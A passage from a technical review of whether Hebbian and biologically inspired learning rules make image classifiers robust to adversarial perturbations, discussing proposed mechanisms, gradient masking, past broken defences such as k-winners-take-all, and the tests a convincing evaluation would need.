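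They tested the method only with FGSM, using a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. The last two rows of the table show a variant that generates images from random numbers instead of labels and uses a second network to classify images as real or generated. The bidirectional networks in these rows finished with a period of ordinary training.

| Network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, bidirectional | FGSM, ordinary | FGSM, bidirectional |
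|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no hidden layer | 92.7% | 87.8% | 4.2% | 60.1% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 16 neurons | 94.6% | 90.5% | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| MNIST, two convolutional layers | 99.2% | 98.5% | 5.1% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers | 71.3% | 54.2% | 17.3% | 33.7% |

The gains vary widely. Adding a hidden layer of 16 neurons to the simplest network removed most of the benefit, while FGSM barely affected the convolutional network on MNIST. That 95.9% result still needs to be tested with PGD, because FGSM was misleading for the Krotov–Hopfield network. On CIFAR-10, robustness improved by about 16 points, but clean accuracy fell by 17. Pontes-Filho and Liwicki reported results from the training iteration with the best test accuracy, which slightly inflates the clean scores.

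### Can local rules scale to photographs?

None of these attack results for local rules used colour photographs, partly because a single layer trained by a local rule classifies photographs poorly even without an attack. In preliminary tests, Moraitis and colleagues reached 50.27% on CIFAR-10. In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) obtained only 43.9% with a similar network, and 32.9% after adding a second layer of the same kind. TEXP's accuracy under ℓ∞ attack was 41.5%, so a single SoftHebb layer could lose only 2.4 to 8.8 percentage points under attack and still match it.

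Journé and colleagues got SoftHebb to work in deeper networks by making its layers convolutional. Each layer processes small patches of its input, learns from one pass through the training images, and is frozen before the next layer starts learning. The image resolution halves and the number of filters quadruples from each layer to the next. A linear classifier is trained with labels on the final features.

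With four layers, this network reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.0% for a four-layer network trained by backpropagation. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a deep SoftHebb network reached 27.3%, far above chance but well below the 75.5% of the ordinary ResNet-50 in the TEXP experiments.

The deep version also adds an anti-Hebbian term. It keeps SoftHebb's update for the most active neuron and reverses its sign for all the others. For the four neurons in the earlier table, the multipliers become 0.72, −0.18, −0.09 and −0.01. SoftHebb's shares add up to 1, so the combined push is larger than the pull whenever the winner's share is below one half, which is likely in a layer with many filters. The anti-Hebbian part can therefore be much stronger than in HaH, where the combined push is only a tenth of the pull. Journé and colleagues list the anti-Hebbian term among the most important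 elements for learning useful deep features.

Whether it also helps against attacks is unknown. Journé and colleagues list the single-layer network's robustness among SoftHebb's advantages, but their main results for the deep network are accuracies on clean images, and no published attack on it is known.

The single-layer result may not hold for the deep network, because the two networks process their activations differently. The original SoftHebb network passes softmax outputs to its classifier. The deep one uses the softmax for learning, but subtracts the layer's mean from its activations and raises them to a power before passing them forward. It also includes batch normalisation and pooling. If the softmax helped protect the shallow network, the deep one may lack that protection. The deep network's code is public, so other researchers could test its robustness by running AutoAttack on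 the CIFAR-10 version.

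## Why might Hebbian features resist small perturbations?

Some Hebbian networks withstand attacks better than ordinary ones, but the reason is much less clear. Their resemblance to the brain does not sufficiently explain it. Inoue and colleagues describe biological networks as inherently resilient to adversarial perturbations, but *Exploring Biologically Inspired Mechanisms of Adversarial Robustness* (Holzhausen, Merlid and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that neurons in the primate visual cortex are more susceptible than adversarially trained networks. A better explanation would identify what Hebbian learning does to a network's features and show that this makes them harder to attack.

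### Strong activations, noise and attacks

Cekic and colleagues designed HaH around the idea that strong activations are harder to corrupt than weak ones. A simple calculation supports this for a single filter in the first layer. The filter's 27 weights form a vector of length 1, so an attacker who changes every pixel value by up to 2/255 can shift its response by at most 2/255 × √27, or about 0.041. That is about 2% of a response of 2.0 but 20% of a response of 0.2.

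Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically shifts the same filter's response by 0.1, more than the attack does. Yet the attack does more damage than the noise in HaH's results, so the size of the disturbance to individual filters does not decide the outcome.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ2 length of the change | Shift in one first-layer filter | Shift in a neuron connected to all 3,072 values | HaH accuracy |
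|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | about 5.5 | typically 0.10 | typically 0.10 | 64.0% |
| ℓ∞ attack, budget 2/255 | at most 0.43 | at most 0.041 | at most 0.43 | 21.5% |

The noise is about 13 times as long as the largest possible ℓ∞ attack, but along any one direction it typically moves the image by only 0.1.

The attacker's advantage over random noise appears when later layers combine many responses, because random changes partly cancel out, while an attacker can choose changes that don't. Suppose a later neuron averages filter responses from separate patches. With six patches, noise typically shifts the average by about 0.041, and an attack can shift it by the same amount. With 100 patches, the typical shift from noise falls to 0.01, but an attack can still shift the average by 0.041.

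A network can score well on noisy images and still be seriously vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Suppose the nearest decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, is flat and 0.25 away from an image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 crosses it about once in 160 tries, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 can always reach it. Real boundaries curve, so this is only a rough guide.

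Strong, sparse activations plausibly explain why HaH resists noise. They explain less about its resistance to attack, because an attacker can leave the strong activations alone and change which weaker ones pass the threshold, or accumulate small changes over many locations.

### Templates that resemble whole objects

Another explanation is that Hebbian learning produces prototypes, which are templates of whole objects. For example, a classifier might have two templates of length 1, a and b, one for each class, and choose the class whose template gives the larger response. If the image is identical to a, the smallest ℓ2 change that reaches the decision boundary is (b − a)/2. This change removes half of a and adds half of b, so the altered image is an equal blend of the two.

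The length of this change is √((1 − c)/2), where c is the cosine similarity between the templates. It is 0.5 when c = 0.5 but only 0.22 when c = 0.9, so very similar templates offer little protection. Anti-Hebbian updates could in principle help by making templates less similar. Tambaş and colleagues measured a drop in similarity after adding the Krotov–Hopfield rule, but by this formula it would lengthen the shortest attack by only 3 to 5%. This estimate is rough because their templates did not each represent a class.

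Krotov and Hopfield tested the value of prototypes more directly in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017). A dense associative memory is a network that stores many templates, with a power n that controls how strongly the best matches dominate. In their classifier, a template whose match with the image is m contributes roughly in proportion to mⁿ⁻¹. If two templates have matches of 1.0 and 0.9, the first contributes 1.1 times as much as the second when n = 2, but about 21 times as much when n = 30.

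Krotov and Hopfield trained four networks on MNIST, each with 2,000 templates, with n set to 2, 3, 20 or 30. At low n, many templates contribute to each decision, and each tends to encode a feature that several digits share. At high n, only a few contribute, and most templates are prototypes that resemble a single digit. *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* had introduced these two regimes. All four networks had error rates between 1.4% and 1.8% on clean images, so using prototypes had little effect on accuracy. The networks learned by backpropagation with labels, so the experiment tests prototypes but not Hebbian learning.

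Krotov and Hopfield attacked each network by moving images along the gradient towards its second choice of digit until the two choices tied. With n = 2 or 3, the resulting image looked like the original with a little speckle. With n = 30, it looked like two digits merged, or like the original with a faint second digit over it. Every step had a fixed length, so a small gradient alone could not have stopped the attack.

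They then made 10,000 adversarial images with each network and tested the other networks on them. The network with n = 30 correctly classified 97% of the images that had fooled the networks with n = 2 and 3. Attacks made with the n = 30 network did transfer to those two, as expected if the images contain parts of another digit.

The 97% transfer result is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. Krotov and Hopfield stopped each attack one step past the decision boundary of the network it targeted, so images made against low-n networks contained very small changes. A white-box attacker would target the n = 30 network itself. The merged digits are better evidence of robustness to that attacker, but they only show what the changes look like and don't measure robust accuracy.

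### Why prototypes can protect a network

*Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting* (Thériault and Tantari, 2024) studies prototypes in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. A teacher network has a hidden pattern of N values, each +1 or −1, and generates noisy examples of it. A student network stores the examples and moves towards states of lower energy, which can recover the pattern. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2025) compares this movement to a ball rolling into a valley.

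When the teacher adds little noise, each example is close to the hidden pattern and acts as a prototype. Even if an attacker pushes the student towards one of the examples, the student still ends up close to the right answer. When the teacher adds a lot of noise, each example is almost unrelated to the pattern and acts as a feature. The student then has to combine many examples, and settling on any single one gives a wrong answer.

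Thériault and Tantari calculated how large an attack the student can withstand in the noisy case. The attacker starts from the correct pattern and replaces a fraction ε of its values with values from one example. In the case they simulated, the student recovers the pattern if

ε < A^(1/(p−1)) / (1 + A^(1/(p−1)))

Here p is the number of values that interact at once, and A is the number of examples, rescaled for the size of the network. With p = 4, the student tolerates replacement of up to half the values when A = 1 and up to two thirds when A = 8. In the simulated network of 1,024 values, A = 1 corresponds to about 175,000 examples. The simulations closely matched the formula when the attacker used a typical example. Random replacements were far less effective because they don't push the student towards any particular example.

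This explains how prototypes could remove one kind of adversarial example, but the model has only one hidden pattern. A classifier also has prototypes for the wrong classes, and an attacker can move an image towards one of those. Protection then depends on how far apart the classes are.

Another theoretical result is less relevant to classifiers. Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, considers an adversary who keeps flipping neurons while a network recalls a stored pattern. The stated guarantee tolerates flips to a fraction ρ of the neurons in each full round of updates if

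ρ < ½ (1/n − 2(n − 1)P/Nⁿ⁻¹)

where P is the number of stored patterns and N the number of neurons. When P is small, the limit is about 17% for n = 3 but less than 2% for n = 30. It therefore falls as n rises, whereas the digit classifiers seemed to become more robust. The two results need not conflict, since Gaikwad's is a worst-case bound for a different task. The proof sketch also supports less than full recovery. If the flips continue, its equation allows the errors to settle at just under half the neurons when ρ is near the limit, and a pattern with half its values wrong is no better than a random guess.

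Prototypes are a reasonable explanation for SoftHebb's robustness, since its templates approach cluster centres and the altered images that fooled it often resembled another digit. But Zanola's Krotov–Hopfield network also had many digit-like templates and failed under FGSM, so such templates are not enough to make a network robust. Whole-object prototypes also cannot explain the effect of TEXP's single layer or HaH's first one, whose filters cover only 3 × 3 pixels.

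### Smoother representations

A representation is the pattern of responses that an image produces in a layer. If the representation changes smoothly with the image, a small change to the image causes only a small change in the responses. The Jacobian, J, lists how much each response changes with each pixel. For a small enough perturbation δ, the representation changes by at most about ‖J‖ × ‖δ‖.

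Another way to study smoothness is to measure how a layer's responses vary across many images. Principal component analysis divides that variation into independent directions and ranks them by variance. In a power-law spectrum, the variance in direction i is

λᵢ = λ₁ i⁻ˢ

Suppose the variance of the responses along their nth principal direction is proportional to n^-s. The tenth direction then has a tenth of the variance of the first if s = 1, and a hundredth if s = 2. *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Jiang, Zhou and Huang, 2020) describes a theory based on recordings from the visual cortex of mice. According to the theory, if s is less than 1 + 2/d, where d is the dimension of the set of images, the representation must be fractal, and tiny changes to an image can cause large changes in the responses. A larger s makes the representation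 smoother, but it then encodes less fine detail. In the mice, s was slightly above 1.

Holzhausen and colleagues tested whether such a spectrum explains robustness. They trained a Krotov–Hopfield layer on CIFAR-10 with a conventional output layer, and compared it with four networks of similar design trained by backpropagation. One had no added regularisation. Each of the others added one term to the loss, which penalised large weights (L2), penalised the Jacobian, or pushed the spectrum towards s = 1. They tested the networks with random noise, FGSM and ten-step PGD.

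| Network | Power-law spectrum? | Jacobian norm of the hidden layer | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krotov–Hopfield | Yes | Low | Highest |
| L2 penalty | No | Lowest | Second |
| Jacobian penalty | No | Low | Third |
| No regularisation | No | Highest | Poor |
| Spectral regularisation | Yes | Intermediate | Poor, and worst under noise |

The regularisation results are evidence against the spectrum being the cause of robustness. Forcing a power law did not make a network robust, while the L2 and Jacobian penalties improved robustness without producing a power law. The Krotov–Hopfield layer already had a power-law spectrum before training, when its weights were random. Holzhausen and colleagues also removed hidden units with noisy weights before the main analysis, which made the trained layer's spectrum cleaner.

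Smoothness itself fits the results better. The three most robust networks had the lowest Jacobian norms, although the network with the L2 penalty had the lowest norm and was only the second most robust. Holzhausen and colleagues attribute part of the Krotov–Hopfield network's robustness to the limit that its rule places on the size of the weights. They mapped the norms on a plane around one example image, so the values may not represent the whole test set.

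A hidden layer's Jacobian also omits the effect of the output layer. In a ReLU network, halving the hidden weights and doubling the output weights halves the hidden layer's Jacobian but leaves every classification unchanged. This may be why spectral regularisation lowered the norm without improving robustness. Holzhausen and colleagues suggest instead that the regularisation produced a more folded representation.

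The robustness ranking is also limited because Holzhausen and colleagues attacked only the images that each network had classified correctly. This puts every network at 100% accuracy before the attack, but it gives less accurate networks an easier set of images. The Krotov–Hopfield network was the most robust but had low clean accuracy, so some of its advantage may come from this selection. The ranking also contrasts with the PGD test by Inoue and colleagues, which a restricted Krotov–Hopfield network failed.

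Jiang and colleagues found another problem with using the spectrum to explain adversarial robustness. They trained deep networks on MNIST with a separate classification error at each layer, and added perturbations to each layer's input. As Gaussian noise increased, accuracy and the exponent s fell together, almost linearly in the first three layers. Under FGSM, the direction of this relationship varied. A smoother spectrum therefore indicated resistance to noise more reliably than resistance to attacks.

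### Pulling classes together and pushing them apart

A layer can also learn to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes further apart. Xie, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Fermi-Bose Machine achieves both generalization and adversarial robustness*, did this with a cost that acts on pairs of images. If D² is the squared distance between two images' representations, the cost, leaving aside a penalty on large weights, is

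½ D² for two images of the same class

½ max(0, d_F − D²) for two images of different classes

Training lowers this loss by drawing same-class pairs together and pushing different-class pairs apart until their squared distance reaches the target d_F. With d_F = 1, a different-class pair at a squared distance of 0.4 has a loss of 0.3, and one at 1 or more has none. Each hidden layer trains separately, without an error signal from later layers, but training requires labels to identify which pairs share a class.

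The cost has a close connection to Hebbian learning. For a linear neuron with weights w, two images that differ by v produce responses that differ by w · v. Gradient descent on the same-class cost then gives

Δw = −η (w · v) v

For two images of the same class, the update is the plain anti-Hebbian rule applied to the difference between them. For images of different classes, the sign is positive while the pair is too close, which gives the plain Hebbian rule. Training therefore makes the neuron less sensitive to variation within a class and more sensitive to variation between classes. Ideally, a perturbation could then affect the layer only by resembling the difference between two classes. Xie and colleagues' updates contain extra factors because they used tanh neurons, whose outputs flatten at large positive and negative inputs.

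Xie and colleagues tested a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Without adversarial training, it was more robust than a similar network trained by backpropagation. As the target distance d_F increased, robustness to FGSM rose sharply within a narrow range and then levelled off, while robustness to random noise reached a peak. This dependence on d_F supports the geometric explanation, because they changed d_F while keeping the same learning method.

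In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to three hidden layers. They replaced the target distance with a target ratio between the squared distances of different-class and same-class pairs, usually set slightly above 1. A ratio of 1.1, which they used to compare theory and experiment, corresponds to only about a 5% difference in distance. They also gave each layer a classification loss, calculated through a fixed random output layer that they discarded after training.

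On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, these networks were about as accurate on clean images as those trained by backpropagation, but lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM and Gaussian noise. Robustness increased from the first hidden layer to the third. The variances of the weaker principal components also fell faster than in the backpropagation network, which Ren and colleagues take as a sign of a smoother representation.

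Neither study used a gradient attack stronger than FGSM in its main experiments. The tanh neurons in both can saturate, which leaves FGSM little gradient to follow, so PGD would be a necessary check. The results also don't establish that unsupervised Hebbian learning produces the same geometry. HaH's cost function and SoftHebb's feature learning use no labels, and two images of different classes can look more alike than two images of the same class. Ren and colleagues use Hebbian connections in a supplementary theoretical model, but they train the actual network by minimising the distance and classification losses.

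### Ordinary training can look Hebbian

All these explanations assume that Hebbian learning differs meaningfully from ordinary training, but *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning* (Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin, 2026) shows that the two can be hard to distinguish. Many networks train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Koplow and colleagues found that this can make the rest of the update resemble a Hebbian one, even without an explicit Hebbian rule.

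The reason is a balance of forces. For one neuron, write the complete update as g − γw, where g is the learning signal and γ is the strength of the decay. When training has nearly settled, the average update is close to zero, so the average of g is about γw. The plain Hebbian update is yx, with y = w · x. The inner product of the two averages is

γw · average(yx) = γ × average(y²)

which is positive unless the neuron never responds. The learning signal has to lengthen the weights to offset the decay, and the plain Hebbian rule also lengthens them.

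Koplow and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the learning signal and the plain Hebbian update at the end of training. The networks in the table learned to reproduce the outputs of another network.

| Network and learning signal | No decay | γ = 0.0005 | γ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, gradient descent | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Transformer, gradient descent | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
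| Small fully connected network, random signal | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The random signal came from an untrained network and contained no information about the error, so the network could not learn from it. Its similarity to Hebbian learning still rose with weight decay. In that test, Koplow and colleagues chose the sign of the update to keep the weights near a target length, which helps explain the result.

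Noise has the opposite effect. Suppose a neuron should respond with 1, but random changes to its weights make it respond with 1.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half. The corrections are −0.2 and +0.2. Multiplying each by the response gives −0.24 and +0.16, which average −0.04, so the correction opposes the Hebbian update on average. For linear regression, Koplow and colleagues calculated that learning should switch from Hebbian to anti-Hebbian where γ is proportional to the variance of the noise. Their simulations of small regression networks matched this prediction.

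Koplow and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the effect of noise beyond the last few layers of large networks or in other tasks, including classification. Some larger networks also had anti-Hebbian updates despite strong weight decay, which their theory doesn't yet explain. In the small regression networks, validation performance was best when the average update was neither Hebbian nor anti-Hebbian.

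These experiments did not include adversarial attacks, but they affect how to interpret the robustness results. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay shrinks weights in the same way as an L2 penalty, and the L2 penalty made the networks of Holzhausen and colleagues more robust. Weight decay could therefore produce both Hebbian-looking updates and some robustness, without the updates causing the robustness.

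Despite the resemblance, when learning balances weight decay, the average learning signal points along w and makes it longer, whereas the Hebbian gradients in HaH and TEXP change its direction. Finding Hebbian-looking updates in a robust network is therefore weak evidence that they made it robust. A much better test is to remove the Hebbian objective and leave the rest of the network unchanged, as Puranik and colleagues did with TEXP.

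## Have the gains held up against adaptive attacks?

Nobody seems to have published an attack designed for HaH, TEXP or SoftHebb, so all of their robustness figures come from standard attacks. The figures may hold against adaptive attacks, but k-winners-take-all, a defence that also discards weaker activations, lost almost all of its accuracy when attackers adapted to it.

The papers on SoftHebb, HaH and TEXP report no tests against adaptive attacks, which is unusual. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks in their original papers grew from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, before these three papers appeared. The tests may be missing because none of the three presents its method purely as a security measure.

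### How a standard attack can overstate robustness

A standard attack uses the same procedure on every network, and small choices in that procedure can change the measured robustness. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, attacked conventional networks that already had some robustness, using versions of PGD from AutoAttack. The version that simply raises the classification loss left one CIFAR-10 network with 70.28% accuracy, while the version that aims at particular wrong classes left it with 67.29%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the accuracies were 37.43% and 31.28%. AutoAttack normally includes the stronger version, so the HaH and TEXP results probably don't overstate robustness for this reason, but SoftHebb's may.

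HaH and TEXP also contain operations that could mislead any attack that relies on gradients. The hard threshold is the most worrying. Suppose a filter's threshold is 1.20 and its output at one location is 1.19. The block passes on a zero, and the gradient through that location is also zero, even though raising the output by 0.02 would make the block pass on 1.21. Because HaH keeps a fixed 20% of each filter's outputs, another location would then drop to zero.

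Such switches are probably close together. If a filter's 1,024 outputs were normally distributed, neighbouring values near the cut would differ by about 1/290 of a standard deviation on average, and the first layer has 64 filters. TEXP's threshold also cuts outputs off abruptly.

Abrupt changes can even make the gradient point the wrong way. If an attacker moves an image steadily in one direction, the loss might fall by 5 per unit of distance between one switch and the next, but jump by 0.1 at each switch. With a switch every 0.01 units, the loss rises by a net 0.05 over each interval, or 5 per unit. The gradient is still −5 at almost every point, so PGD would turn back. Comparing the loss at two points 0.1 units apart would show the overall rise.

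A saturated softmax causes a different problem, because its gradient is tiny. PGD under the ℓ∞ norm can still work, since it uses only the gradient's sign, but it fails when the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid with an input of 18 rounds to 1, so calculating its slope as z(1 − z), where z is the output, gives zero instead of 0.000000015. Such numerical problems can arise by accident. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke took the exponential of its outputs and then the logarithm, which changes nothing mathematically but made the gradients unstable. Removing that step was enough to break the defence.

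TEXP's softmax is too mild to cause this, and the one in SoftHebb's hidden layer is probably too mild as well. After training, that layer's weighted inputs should lie between about 0 and 1, so with a base of 1,000 and ignoring biases, one neuron's share can be at most about 1,000 times another's. SoftHebb's output layer is more likely to cause trouble, because the usual classification loss has almost no gradient if the classifier there becomes extremely confident. AutoAttack's alternative loss would be a useful check, because it compares the differences between class scores and doesn't change when all the scores are scaled up.

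HaH also divides every output in a block by a denominator that includes M_max, the mean response at the strongest location. The gradient of M_max goes entirely to that location, and moves if another location overtakes it. For the nearly blank patch in the earlier example, M_max accounts for 0.100 of the 0.114 in the denominator, so raising it by 10% would lower the patch's outputs by about 8%. This is a smaller obstacle than the threshold because the outputs change gradually, but a change at one location can push activations across their thresholds elsewhere in the image.

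### What each network has faced

| Network | Images | Attacks reported |
|---|---|---|
| HaH | CIFAR-10 | PGD, fast minimum-norm attack, AutoAttack, unnamed gradient-free attacks |
| TEXP | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack in three norms |
| SoftHebb, one layer | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | PGD with 200 steps and five restarts |
| SoftHebb, deep | None | None |
| Krotov–Hopfield networks | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, PGD with 10 or 40 steps |
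| Inoue and colleagues' rule | MNIST | FGSM, PGD with 40 steps |
| Bidirectional learning | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | FGSM |
| Fermi–Bose machine and its deeper successor | MNIST, greyscale CIFAR-10 | FGSM in the main experiments |

HaH has been tested against the widest range of attacks. Cekic and colleagues report that gradient-free attacks were no more effective than gradient-based ones and conclude that HaH does not mask gradients.

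Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, explain why this test makes sense for classifiers. A black-box attack can succeed where masked gradients defeat a white-box one, so, unlike a cryptographic system, a classifier that withstands an attacker who knows everything may still fail against one who knows less. They also point out that a form of gradient masking can defeat black-box attacks that rely on the network's confidence scores. A threshold might do this too. If tiny changes to the image make the scores jump up and down, it is hard to find by trial and error which changes help the attack.

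Cekic and colleagues do not name the gradient-free attacks, give their results or state how many queries they used. Their finding rules out the simplest kind of gradient masking, in which an easy black-box attack would have worked, but not a kind that hampers both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. This gap is more serious because the threshold is essential to HaH's measured robustness.

TEXP's evidence is better in one respect, because adding the Hebbian objective raised accuracy under attack while the softmax and the type of threshold stayed the same. The threshold alone therefore cannot explain the gain. Training might still have made gradient masking worse, for example by making activations jump further when they cross the threshold. Puranik and colleagues report only a combined score for AutoAttack's four attacks, so it is unclear whether the query-only attack broke images that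 the gradient attacks missed.

SoftHebb was tested only against PGD, but Moraitis and colleagues tuned that attack with some care. They varied the number of steps and found that 200 were enough. They also searched for a good step size, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as both 0.33 of the budget and 0.01/0.3, which equals 0.033. Either step size would let the attack cross the whole budget more than three times in 200 steps. PGD therefore probably did about as well as it could, but a different attack might do better. There is less reason to suspect masking in SoftHebb than in HaH, because SoftHebb has no hard threshold and its softmax changes smoothly.

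Gradient masking can't explain the gains against random noise in any of these networks, since generating the noise doesn't use gradients. But HaH's ablation showed that better resistance to noise doesn't always bring better resistance to attacks, so those gains don't establish that the networks withstand adaptive attacks.

### What happened to k-winners-take-all

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) tried to make adversarial examples hard to find instead of eliminating them. They replaced each ReLU with the k-winners-take-all function, which kept 10% of a layer's activations in their strongest version.

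One proof shows that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change in the direction of the input will very probably change which neurons stay active. The gradient computed at an image therefore applies only to a tiny region around it. Training still works because a small change in the weights alters the active neurons for only a few training images at a time, so the total loss changes fairly smoothly.

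Xiao and colleagues anticipated an attack that replaces the abrupt function with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients. They knew of no suitable approximation and argued that the errors of any approximation would build up from layer to layer. They also checked for gradient masking with black-box attacks, using adversarial examples made on other networks. Without adversarial training, their network kept 62.6% accuracy in the main test of this kind, compared with 13.1% under the best gradient attack. As with HaH, attacks that did not use the network's gradients appeared no more effective than those that did.

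Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 20 to 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss near individual test images and found that it stayed roughly flat, jumped, and flattened again as the input changed by no more than 0.1%.

Their successful attack handled these jumps by estimating the average slope of the loss near the image, using 20,000 randomly perturbed copies at each of 100 steps. This takes about two million evaluations per image, but the method is simple and needed no smooth approximation of the defence.

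The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. The third column shows the lowest result in the original paper.

| Network | Clean | Xiao and colleagues | Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| k-winners-take-all, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | Not tested |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

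The defence removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides, although it had appeared to improve such training by seven points. The attack used during training probably could not reliably find adversarial examples, so the network never learned to resist them.

The black-box check had failed because transfer attacks are often weak. Adversarial examples transfer well only between very similar networks, and training the same architecture from different starting weights does not make two networks similar enough. Cekic and colleagues used a stronger check, since AutoAttack's query-only attack works directly on the target network. Still, k-winners-take-all shows that a black-box attack can fail against a network with severe gradient masking.

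### How similar are HaH and TEXP?

All three methods set weaker activations to zero, but they choose which ones differently. K-winners-take-all ranks every activation in a layer together and does so throughout the network. HaH ranks each filter's outputs separately, in six layers. TEXP compares each filter's outputs with their own mean and standard deviation, in one layer.

HaH and TEXP have fewer abrupt layers, so they may mask gradients less and may also be easier to attack adaptively. An attacker could replace the hard threshold with a gradual one when computing gradients, then check the resulting images on the real network. The objection that this smooth approximation would accumulate errors from layer to layer is weak for HaH's six layers and doesn't apply to TEXP's single layer.

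The purpose of the threshold also differs. Xiao and colleagues used it to create jumps, whereas in HaH and TEXP it is meant to discard noise after training has strengthened the useful activations. If that account is right, an attack that gets past the threshold should still leave part of the robustness gain.

Without adversarial training, the measured robust accuracy of k-winners-take-all networks rose from about 4% to 13% when the share of surviving activations fell from 20% to 10%. Xiao and colleagues expected this, because keeping fewer activations makes the jumps in the network's output larger. Researchers could similarly vary the 20% setting in HaH and measure robustness under standard attacks and an adaptive attack. If robustness improved only under the standard attacks, gradient masking would be the likely explanation.

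### Activation pruning and saturated networks

Stochastic activation pruning discards activations at random, so an attacker gets a different gradient each time, but averaging many gradients can cancel much of that variation. The first published attack on pruning contained an error that weakened the defence. Dhillon and Carlini reported the error in a 2020 erratum and showed that a different attack still reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

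HaH and TEXP keep activations by a deterministic rule, so an attacker does not need to average over random choices. They also train filters to respond strongly, which pruning alone does not do. Puranik and colleagues argue that TEXP therefore loses less information when it discards weak activations. That is a reason to expect better accuracy, but past pruning defences give no grounds for trusting the threshold to stop attacks.

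The other precedent, also inspired by biology, relied on saturation. In *Biologically Inspired Protection of Deep Networks from Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Nayebi and Ganguli trained networks to operate where their activation functions are nearly flat, so that small changes to an image would have little effect on the output. Gradient attacks performed poorly against these networks. Brendel and Bethge replied the same year that the attacks had failed because of limited numerical precision. After they stabilised the gradient calculation, the attacks succeeded.

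This criticism applies less directly to the Hebbian networks. The TEXP layer that Puranik and colleagues tested is far from saturation, and HaH uses ReLUs, which do not flatten out for large positive inputs. The criticism applies much more closely to Zanola's second Krotov–Hopfield network, which has a steep sigmoid.

### Why the lack of a published attack means little

A defence can remain unbroken because nobody has tried to break it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. They also explain that researchers rarely consider breaking a single defence publishable, and that attack papers usually break eight or more at once to reveal a common weakness. HaH, TEXP and SoftHebb come from a small research area, so they may not have attracted such a study.

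Automated attacks could change this. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether an AI agent can break a defence when given the paper and the code. Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 defences with public code. They got the code from 46 papers running, which gave 51 implementations because some papers had several. They also added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course.

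The best agent on the research code broke 21% of those implementations and 54% of the simplified ones. Another agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 13% and 75% respectively. Since the simplified versions also implement published defences, the gap suggests that much of the difficulty came from untidy research code. An agent's failure on this benchmark was therefore poor evidence that a defence worked. A successful attack was not conclusive evidence against a defence either, because Carlini and colleagues may have used settings that did not suit it.

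These scores date from March 2025, and AI agents have improved greatly since then. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because the attack must be carefully tuned to each defence. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed program such as AutoAttack, but it applies less to an agent that can read the code, try an attack, examine why it failed and try another. HaH and TEXP both have public code, so testing them with adaptive attacks should now take much less work than when they were published.

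### What would a convincing evaluation need?

The aim would be to find the strongest attack on each network, starting with simple ones. Tramèr and colleagues found that their successful attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. For the Hebbian networks, the following checks would cover the main doubts:

- Plot the loss along short lines through individual test images. Frequent jumps would show that the ordinary gradient is unreliable before anyone runs a full attack.
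- Increase the number of steps and random restarts until accuracy stops falling. Repeating an attack from new starting points can often lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more.
- Raise the budget until the attack has to succeed. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 10%. A higher score means that the attack has failed.
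- Attack HaH and TEXP with a gradual threshold in the gradient calculation, and separately with slopes averaged over a neighbourhood of the image. Always score the result on the original network.
- Attack SoftHebb with a loss that still works when the classifier is very confident, and with targeted attacks on each wrong class.
- Run several query-only attacks until they stop improving, and publish each one's results and number of queries. Transfer attacks should start from a near copy of the target, such as the same trained network with a softer threshold.
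- Count an image as broken if any of these attacks succeeds, and release the trained weights and attack code. The mistaken first attack on activation pruning shows that attacks need checking too.

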